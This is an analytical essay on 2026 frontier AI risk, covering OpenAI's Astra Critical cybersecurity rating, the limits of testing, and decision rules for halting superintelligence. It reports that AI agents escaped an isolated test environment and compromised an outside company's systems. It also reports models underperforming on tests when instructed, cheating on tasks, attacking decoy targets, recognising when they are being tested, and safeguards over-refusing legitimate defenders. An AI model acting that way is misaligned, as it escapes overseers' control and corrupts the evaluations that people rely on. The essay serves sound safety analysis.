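On 1 September, OpenAI replaced the assumption with evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of attacks using known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of its predecessor, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system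 from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

That conclusion still involved some judgement, because a browser and an operating system, though important, are not obviously "many hardened real-world critical systems". The framework allows for this, since OpenAI's advisers weigh all the evidence and do not apply a fixed pass mark. Most of the published evidence also came from OpenAI, which had an incentive to avoid the Critical label because it delayed a product, and an incentive to apply it because it advertised how powerful the product was.

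OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access later through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Ordinary users got a version trained to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a test set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

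### Why a failed test is weak evidence of a limit

Until Astra, OpenAI relied on inability arguments. It wrote in 2025 that its "models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release.

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model could not break into a bank's payment system. It lists the ways to break in and picks an ability that they all require, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-protected software. It then tests the model on tasks that require the same ability but are somewhat easier than the real attack. If the model fails every task, the developer infers that it would also fail against the bank. This inference fails if the list is incomplete, if the bank has left one old server unprotected, or if the model could have done the tasks with better tools or more tries.

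A model that succeeds in such a test has the ability, but one that fails might still succeed under other conditions. OpenAI tries to reduce this uncertainty by testing versions that rarely refuse, at their strongest settings and with the best tools available. It still regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a finished model.

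The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack 2% of the time. It has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of failing ten test runs in a row, and its developer may then conclude that it cannot carry out the attack. An attacker who runs it 200 times has a 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Arguments that a model is unable to do something dangerous are much stronger when it falls far short. If a model cannot write a short working program, nobody needs to test it on hardened browsers. With a gap that wide, the conclusion would hold despite a good deal of bad luck and missing tools in testing. But the gap shrinks as models improve, so developers lose this kind of argument just as the danger becomes real.

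A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra underperformed in tests without being caught when the company told it to. OpenAI saw this only when it pushed the model to do so, which is no evidence that Astra hid anything in its cybersecurity tests, but the monitors might not have noticed if it had. Under the framework, staff must respond to models that hide their ability by either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or using "a conservative upper bound". An upper bound is hard to set in this case, because the best evidence for it would normally be the test results.

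### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They rarely call a system safe just because they looked for a problem and didn't find one. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since drafted a safety case template for AI, which they call a "cyber inability argument".

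In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. They complain that in the cyber template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. More broadly, they object to calling a system safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions from the first drawings onwards, and test flights are only one step in showing that it is safe.

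The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers. An aircraft engineer chooses how thick to make a turbine blade, while an AI developer trains a model and then has to find out what it can do, so developers have to rely more on tests. But they do make some early choices that affect safety, such as what to leave out of the training data, and Feakins and colleagues are right that an argument made only at release misses those choices. Such an argument also comes too late for a model like Astra, which could have caused harm while OpenAI was still training it.

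### When the measurement itself fails

A test score is a lower bound on ability only if the successes are genuine. Astra's perfect score on the first hacking test would have overstated its ability if it had memorised answers, so OpenAI wrote new questions. Cheating also inflates scores, and it is harder to remove.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. At 40 hours a week, that ranges from less than a day and a half of work to more than six weeks.

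Counting a cheated attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Running more tests would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what to count as a success. Cheating also shows that the model can find loopholes the task's designers overlooked, which is one of the abilities that people worried about a misaligned AI most need to know about.

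The three figures would justify quite different decisions. If a developer planned to tighten its security once a model could do a month's work alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below that threshold by one figure and well above it by another. Readers could not have seen this from a single published number, so METR's range is more useful than any one of the figures, even though it is too wide to be a good estimate of the model's limit.

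### The test that was not isolated

A developer can also argue that a model will do no harm, however skilled it is, because it lacks the permissions or connections it would need. OpenAI's framework lists this as one possible defence against a misaligned model.

A limit of this kind failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here's why it matters*, the agents got past the isolation, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Astra was not involved.

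OpenAI's practices were partly at fault. The company later tested the safeguards it was already using on its public products, and it believes they would have prevented the attack. So the agents had got past the protections around one test, which is much less alarming than getting past every protection OpenAI had. But this also means OpenAI had assumed that the agents' access was limited without checking as carefully as it now does.

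Isolation is especially hard to rely on when testing for hacking, because a model good enough at hacking to be worth isolating may also be good enough to get out. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get around its sandboxing (the software walls around a test) and its monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

OpenAI responded by rebuilding its test environments so that breaking into one part would not by itself open a way to the internet. It also tested whether its models would repeat the offence by giving them the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and planting decoy targets nearby that they were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

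This is a large improvement in how a model behaves, but people should not treat it as a new limit. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that not having seen failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a later variant of Astra for security professionals, exploited an off-limits decoy in 0.07% of runs (about one in 1,400) when it had no explicit safety instructions, and in none when it had them. That rate would be good for one agent doing one job, but a company that ran 100,000 such jobs without the instructions could expect about 70 breaches.

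### From knowledge to results in a laboratory

The evidence so far suggests that developers can easily underestimate a model. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, suggests that they can also overestimate one. The trial tested whether AI models that do well on written biology questions help beginners with laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

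With so few successes, the uncertainty is large. A standard calculation from those counts gives these 95% intervals:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the sequence with AI | 5.2% | 2.0% to 12.6% |
| Completed the sequence without AI | 6.6% | 2.8% to 14.5% |
| Difference (with AI minus without) | −1.4 points | −8.8 to +6.1 points |
| Ratio (with AI divided by without) | 0.79 | 0.22 to 2.8 |

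The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But the results are compatible with AI nearly tripling a small chance of success, so they are poor evidence that AI made no difference. An increase of that size could matter, because a malicious group would not need most of its members to succeed.

The models also date from the middle of 2025, well before GPT-5.6 or Astra, so Hong and colleagues' results don't show what beginners could do with later systems. Still, the trial supports a general point that Davis and MIRI had argued about in the abstract. Someone can have excellent instructions and still contaminate a sample, misjudge a result or run out of time. A misaligned AI that depended on unskilled helpers would face the same difficulty, whatever it knew.

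The finding does not apply well to hacking. A biologist has to carry out advice by hand, while a model that has worked out how to attack a computer can usually carry out the attack itself. In the July incident, the agents did not rely on an inexperienced person to carry out their plan against Hugging Face's systems. Written tests probably overstate what AI can achieve in a laboratory more than what it can do to software, so an analyst should not apply the same discount to both.

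OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The framework defines High in biology and chemistry as the ability to give beginners meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to wonder whether this rating is too cautious, but it could not have justified a lower one because it tested older models and did not rule out a substantial effect.

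### What the precautions cost

The first effects of OpenAI's caution were delays and greater use of computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI intended to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

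The restrictions also hinder some people who protect computer systems. Finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it, and a model often cannot distinguish between users with these two aims. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders found the leading models often refused to help them. Daybreak is OpenAI's remedy, but the most capable tools require a lot of vetting. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a company has to prove its identity, describe what it will do and accept limits on its work, while individual researchers can join only by invitation. A bank can manage that more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software.

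These drawbacks can themselves reduce safety. If attackers have a comparable model from another source and the volunteer has none, a restriction meant to prevent attacks may leave attackers more flaws to exploit. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards caused more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and says it will keep adjusting them.

False alarms affect even people who have nothing to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might flag ordinary work as misuse or as a model acting without permission, and might slow or stop that work. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the action and continue, but in software that another company has built on Astra, the task stops without that option.

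Some false alarms are unavoidable when real misuse is rare. Suppose that one task in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous task it catches. Any monitor for very rare events has this problem, and people who see a thousand false alarms may approve the next flagged task without reading it. OpenAI reduces the problem by running a check that uses little compute on every task and passing only suspicious cases to checks that use more.

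Whether such costs are justified depends on how much danger the restriction removes. For example, a restriction that costs $1 billion in delays and lost use, and guards against a $200 billion disaster, pays for itself on average if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than half a percentage point. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at roughly $200 billion. The required reduction is small, and OpenAI's evidence on 7 August was probably strong enough to expect it. A two-week delay is also easy to reverse, unlike a successful attack on hospitals or power stations.

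The calculation becomes less favourable if the restriction lasts for years or if other developers release equally capable models without it. OpenAI's framework addresses the second case by allowing the company to relax its own safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival.

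### Whether the threshold still means anything

A precautionary label is useful only if it still separates some models from others. By 18 November, OpenAI had placed at least four models at the Critical level: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work.

The four models differ considerably in ability. In a test of attacks on recently discovered browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Even the everyday model reached 50.5%. OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical, so it cannot show these differences.

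The tests also don't all rank the models in the same order. Atom Heart Magazine reports that in one outside evaluation, GPT-6 Cyber completed all 11 scenarios and Astra completed eight. In another, with 288 challenges, Cyber solved 90 and Astra solved 96. A company that had run only the second test would have thought its specialised hacking model was slightly worse than its general one.

Neither GPT-6 Cyber nor the GPT-6.2 models solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. The Critical definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and a model can achieve that while failing against the best-defended ones. The failures therefore don't prove that OpenAI applied the label too early, though a sceptic could reasonably take them as a sign that it did. They are also weak evidence of a lasting limit, for the same reason GPT-5.6's were. OpenAI's models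 went from no complete attacks on hardened targets to several within one generation.

Later models may make such failures even harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when someone was testing it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger thezvi expects test results to become more misleading over time, so he treats stable safety scores as a sign that safety has got worse. This may be too pessimistic, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would outside one, but people relying on the scores need evidence that it does.

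The Critical label still affects how OpenAI releases its models. When OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models, it tightened the restrictions again and admitted that this made the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for legitimate security work. It would have had little reason to give customers a worse product in that respect if it no longer took the label seriously.

The response that the Critical label calls for has changed. In 2025, the rule was to halt development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about that version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out those safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may already have been Critical, OpenAI still described the update as future work. Two weeks later, it announced that Astra was Critical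 and that its safeguards were sufficient.

That judgement may well have been correct, and OpenAI did slow down while it strengthened them. But it decided what counted as sufficient when it already had a finished model and a strong reason to release it. Kent had warned against this for particle colliders, asking physicists to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone calculated the actual one. OpenAI could still follow his advice for the models after Astra by announcing now which further result would make it stop, such as a model solving one of the 15 challenges that no model has solved.

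## The proposal to halt superintelligence: comparing decision rules

OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 after the first tests of one powerful model. Many people want every developer to stop sooner, before anyone builds a model that alarms its testers. Whether they are right depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and partly on how a government should choose when it doesn't know that likelihood.

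### What the proposals would ban

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty in which countries would promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means". Their draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so an AI that beat every expert but could not overpower humanity would not count. The ban would still cover much weaker systems, because nobody knows which further advance would produce a dangerous one.

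Under the draft, nobody could train an AI with more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers would have to report any training run above 10²² operations before starting it. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) in buildings open to international inspectors. The agency running the treaty could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. If there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed, other countries could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage the hardware or destroy it by military force.

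The *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and the public strongly supports it. It had 71,390 signatures by late July 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon among the early signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates.

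People this different can sign the same sentence because it leaves a lot open. Someone who mainly fears mass unemployment could sign without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The Statement sets no limit on computing power and names no inspectors or penalties. Read literally, it would let companies keep improving AI until the next step was superintelligence, while Yudkowsky and Soares would stop them much earlier. But it also requires public support, so even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the ban would continue until the public wanted one.

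*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper for a 2026 conference by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a more detailed plan for a halt, with a coalition led by the United States and China. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under the proposal, people could keep using existing AIs, including some that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and a single development project under international monitoring.

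Limits on computing power alone would not be enough for that long. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group of chips small enough to escape inspection could not easily reach that limit. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could reach the same level of ability in three days instead of two years. The coalition would therefore also ban research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues say such a ban would normally be a bad idea but is necessary here.

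They would accept a gradual start in which countries first share information and build trust. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against smaller first steps because they think the situation is already out of hand. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky described anything less than an effective treaty to shut AI down as "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

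Slowing down is a milder option. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be long enough. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can briefly slow down on its own, but a longer slowdown would need an agreement with its rivals.

### Three options in an invented example

Suppose a government has to choose between letting AI development continue, slowing it down and halting it. It doesn't know whether the limits of a misaligned superintelligence would protect people. The values below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

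| Option | AI's limits protect us | AI's limits do not protect us | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 | 1,010 |
| Slow | 80 | −400 | 410 |
| Halt | 20 | 10 | 80 |

Continuing brings the most benefit if the limits hold and a catastrophe if they don't. Slowing gives up some of the benefit to gain time for safety work. Halting gives up most of the benefit, but people keep the AI they already have and nobody builds the dangerous system.

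A government that maximises expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If p is the probability that AI's limits do not protect us, the totals are

continue: 100 − 1,100p

slow: 80 − 480p

halt: 20 − 10p.

Continuing is best if p is below about 3.2%, slowing is best if it is between about 3.2% and 12.8%, and halting is best above that. The government should include in p the chance that its argument for human-like limits is unsound, as physicists had to do for the collider.

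Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1,000 for continuing, −400 for slowing and 10 for halting, so maximin chooses halting. The rule doesn't use probabilities, and the government only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst. But it can be absurdly cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 or 6 with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5, even if there is a 99% chance that the choice is between 7 and 15.

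Under minimax regret, a government chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an outcome and the best that the government could have achieved in the same circumstances. If AI's limits protect us, a government that halted gets 20 when it could have had 100, so its regret is 80. If they don't, a government that continued gets −1,000 when it could have had 10, so its regret is 1,010. The government should therefore halt under this rule too.

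Maximin and minimax regret don't always agree. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake is worth −12 and the harm to the animals −5. The treatment might save the lake, be unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway, or fail. Maximin recommends against the treatment, because the worst result is −17 with it and −12 without it. Minimax regret recommends the treatment, because the largest regret is 5 with it and 7 without it. Hansson thinks being cautious means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. Others prefer minimax regret because it also counts the benefits lost by being cautious.

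Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and say that governments take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a good argument against carrying on as before, but it doesn't by itself justify a halt. At 10%, the invented values give −10 for continuing, 32 for slowing and 19 for halting, so slowing is best. Halting would be better only if slowing were worth less than −530 when AI's limits fail. Scher and colleagues could reasonably put it that low, since they think alignment may take decades and a short delay might only postpone the catastrophe. Their main disagreement with supporters of a slowdown is about how much the extra time would improve safety.

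The expected values also depend on how much harm a halt would do. If a halt lasted so long that its value was −50 instead of 20 in the case where AI would have been harmless, a government maximising expected value would halt only if p were above about 24%. A government following either cautious rule would still halt, because −50 is much better than −400. Under these rules, the harm done by a precaution makes little difference until it is almost as bad as the disaster.

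### If the halt leads to something worse

The values in the table so far are for a halt that works. Suppose instead that the halt drives the research into a secret military laboratory, whose staff build a misaligned superintelligence with fewer safeguards than a company would have used. If AI's limits don't protect us, the value of halting then falls from 10 to −1,100.

Slowing is now the best option under both cautious rules. Its worst outcome is −400, compared with −1,000 for continuing and −1,100 for halting. Its largest regret is 20, compared with 600 for continuing and 700 for halting. A government maximising expected value would never halt, because continuing would be better than halting whether or not the limits held.

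Supporters of a halt would object that the secret project is only a possibility. If there is a 20% chance that AI's limits don't protect us, halting has a higher expected value than slowing as long as the chance that the halt leads to the secret project is below about 15%. If the chance that the limits don't protect us is 50%, that threshold rises to about 32%. These probabilities make no difference under maximin, because the worst outcome of halting is −1,100 whether the secret project is almost certain or a one in a million possibility.

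Precaution favours different policies depending on which catastrophes someone lists. The law professor Cass Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, objects that any attempt to guard against every risk forbids "every imaginable step, including no step at all", because risks exist on all sides. A supporter of the halt can list extinction, while an opponent can list a secret project to build superintelligence, or a war that begins when one country bombs another's data centres to enforce the treaty.

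Both of those dangers are plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea left the treaty and acquired them too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In response, they propose intelligence gathering, inspections and protection for whistleblowers, but say it is hard to predict how well these would work.

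A fair comparison has to check every option for the same dangers. Critics of a halt worry that a government that monitors chips and researchers could become authoritarian. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence and use it to control everyone else. Tyranny should therefore appear in the rows for continuing and slowing as well as the row for halting.

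The −400 for slowing may itself be an average. If a slowdown would end in either full catastrophe or success, its worst outcome is still −1,000. In the version with the secret project, maximin would then rank slowing and continuing equally. Robust decision making, which means choosing options that do acceptably well in many possible futures, is one way to depend less on a single table like this.

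### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) tried to say when maximin is reasonable, using ideas from John Rawls. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sets four conditions:

- Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or anyone's estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
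- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where a homeowner pays a premium she will hardly miss so that a fire can't ruin her. He thinks maximin under these conditions captures the core of the precautionary principle, a family of principles that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm is likely.

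The probabilities for AI are certainly insecure. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a figure that Kraus calls premature, while many forecasters put the risk of extinction this century at 10% or less. But as Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, an analyst who can't give a single probability may still be able to say that a risk is between 1% and 10%. With the original invented values, continuing is best at 1%, slowing is best at 10%, and halting isn't best anywhere in between. A government with good grounds for that range would discard this information if it used maximin.

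A catastrophe from AI also seems realistic enough to count. The philosopher David Resnik proposes that a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based for example on precedent, analogy or fit with existing knowledge. He doesn't require a probability. AI developers already struggle to control what their systems do, and RAND's sceptical researchers could not rule out that AI could cause extinction. That is enough to take the threat seriously, though far from enough to show that it is likely. The history of secret nuclear programmes makes the secret AI project realistic too.

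Few people would dispute that extinction is unacceptable, but the condition about gains is harder to meet because a halt would require enormous sacrifices. Scher and colleagues admit that it would forgo beneficial AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Some philosophers would say that extinction is so bad that no benefit could justify risking it, in which case the size of these sacrifices hardly matters. But a patient who will die within ten years without a new treatment may care very much about what a halt delays. Exceptions for medical AI would reduce that loss but not eliminate it.

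The halt must also guarantee its minimum, which it does only if it holds everywhere for as long as necessary. If a secret project could defeat it, the guaranteed minimum is −1,100, and Gardiner's conditions give no reason to prefer a halt. The maximin case for a halt therefore depends heavily on whether compliance can be verified, which is a practical question about chips and inspectors that decision rules can't answer.

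*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues that precaution doesn't come down to a single rule, and that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's intuitions about caution better than his principle does. That seems a sensible way to think about AI too. A captain in fog can slow down, post a lookout and keep away from the rocks without deciding which of these is the most precautionary. Governments could similarly track chips, tighten security and slow the largest training runs before agreeing on a theory of precaution.

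### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

Sunstein is more suspicious of maximin than Gardiner is. In the abstract of *Maximin* (2020), he calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. But he finds it attractive under certain conditions. One condition is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also favour eliminating them.

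In that case, the argument for a halt depends little on maximin. With the original invented values, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI's limits won't protect us can defend a halt by expected value alone. Someone who relies on maximin because nobody knows the probability can't also quote 20% as though it were well established. Campaigners for a halt sometimes use both arguments together, but each needs its own justification.

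In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks. He thinks that when people can't assign a probability to a possible catastrophe, they may do well to identify the worst cases and choose the policy that avoids the worst of them. He wants this principle to be narrow, and he wants governments to consider carefully the costs of precautions and the dangers they create.

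Superintelligence looks like the kind of risk he has in mind. The potential harm is as large as any, and many experts doubt that anyone can calculate its probability. But because he also considers costs, the principle supports precautions such as monitoring chips and securing AI models better than it supports a worldwide halt. Those measures cost much less, and they would remain useful if the danger were smaller than people feared. To justify the halt as well, its supporters have to show that the cheaper precautions would leave too much risk and that the halt would not create a comparable danger.

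Scher and colleagues think some AI-enabled attacks would take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against, and that an attacker could strike before defenders had repaired the weaknesses. They also doubt that AI can be used to solve the alignment problem, because an early AI may be too weak to solve it quickly, and one capable enough to do so might already be dangerous. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI between these two, capable enough to produce useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. If he is right, a slowdown that gave researchers time to use such an AI might be worth considerably more than Scher and colleagues think.

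### Does the law already require precaution?

Some lawyers think governments have a duty to act whether or not they accept these arguments. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states must regulate AI to reduce the possible risk of extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on the right to life, which they say obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

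This would be a duty to regulate, and a state might meet it without halting development, for example through security rules or licences for the largest AI projects. The duty is also open to dispute because, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, lawyers still debate the exact legal content of the precautionary principle.

How much the precautionary principle demands depends on its wording. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government applying this to AI would still have to ask whether a halt was cost-effective. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and campaigners meeting at Wingspread in the United States adopted a stronger version, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to do something risky. The Statement on Superintelligence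 is closer to the Wingspread version, because its ban would remain until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe. Someone could therefore consistently accept the Rio version and reject the Statement.

### From danger to treaty

Even a convincing case that superintelligence would be dangerous leaves part of the case for a treaty unfinished. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined this as a test of their method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety argument. They divide Yudkowsky and Soares's argument into four claims:

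- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
- The resulting system would not have goals compatible with human survival.
- It could overpower human control.
- The first lethal failure would be final.

Supporters of the treaty must also show that it is the best way to avoid the catastrophe and that countries need to adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares argue these points far less fully than the four claims. Those claims are mostly about how likely it is that AI's limits won't protect us, and how bad the result would be. In the table, more evidence for them would make continuing look worse, but it would not show that a halt would hold.

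Scher and colleagues give reasons for acting soon. The longer governments wait, the more chips will spread around the world and the more likely states are to build secret AI facilities. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also have to stop people from running it, which is harder than preventing a large training run. These are good reasons to start locating chips and developing ways to inspect them, but weaker reasons for an immediate halt, because a government could first develop the means to enforce a halt and decide later whether to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this approach because they doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

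Barrett and colleagues also consider whether a country could reverse its choice. A country that signed the treaty could later withdraw and resume development, and one that refused could later sign. But refusing is reversible only until someone builds a superintelligence that escapes control, and perhaps nobody will know in advance when that will be. Signing is easier to undo, although a country that halted while its rivals cheated might fall too far behind economically or militarily to recover. If wrongly signing and wrongly refusing were otherwise equally likely, this difference would favour signing.

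They also criticize the treaty's supporters for concentrating on superintelligence, when people could use weaker AI to cause a catastrophe, or institutions could gradually decay as people came to rely on it. They add that the argument for a treaty assumes developers will keep using current training methods, when a different method might produce safer systems. A ban on new methods could prevent researchers from discovering one that was easier to align. Scher and colleagues worry instead that a new method could need so little computing power that inspectors couldn't detect its use. Both are possible, which is a reason to let researchers study new methods under supervision rather than ban all such work.

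### Pascal's mugging

Critics of the case for a halt sometimes compare it to Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for £10 and promises to return tomorrow with £20 billion. Even if the victim thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected return is £20, so she should hand over the £10 if she maximises expected value. If she lowers the chance to one in a trillion, the stranger can promise £20 trillion. He can always name a larger sum, so she would have to pay anyone who promised enough.

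The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose extinction is so terrible that continuing and slowing are each worth minus a trillion if AI's limits fail, with the other original values unchanged. Halting then has the highest expected value if the chance of failure is above about 1 in 12.5 billion. With stakes this large, almost no evidence about the probability would change the decision. An opponent of the halt could argue the same way, claiming that superintelligence might give trillions of people wonderful lives and that a halt might prevent this forever, and the decision would then depend on which side imagined the larger stakes.

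People also judge such risks badly when they don't do the arithmetic. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that a frightening possibility can make people overreact because they neglect how unlikely it is. Barrett and colleagues warn that people can also underreact, because their concern doesn't grow in proportion to very large harms. Someone may feel no worse about eight billion deaths than about eight million. Either bias could affect a government considering a halt, so a strong feeling that the danger is absurd is no more reliable than strong dread.

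But as *Big Bang, Low Bar* pointed out, many estimates of the risk from AI aren't tiny. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Also in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the world, said there was a 20% chance that AI would be catastrophic. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. People buy insurance against much less likely events, and that isn't considered a case of Pascal's mugging.

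Sceptics answer that these figures have no sound basis. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there is no data on how often one would cause extinction. Expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting extinction, and averaging many guesses doesn't fix the lack of data. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because a civilisation-scale catastrophe need not kill everyone, and the survey asked about a world in which AI already outperforms people at everything. In that survey, 10% was not a typical answer, since 62% of respondents gave a lower figure or no figure. Druzin and colleagues themselves say that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not claim that it is very likely, only that the risk is unclear and nobody can dismiss it.

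The sceptics are right that nobody should treat 10% as a measured risk. But the charge of Pascal's mugging requires the probability to be tiny, and someone who says that nobody knows the probability can't also claim to know that it is tiny. People can also examine the evidence about AI and argue over it, whereas the stranger in the thought experiment offers only his word. So the comparison fails, and the danger deserves some precaution even without a trustworthy number.

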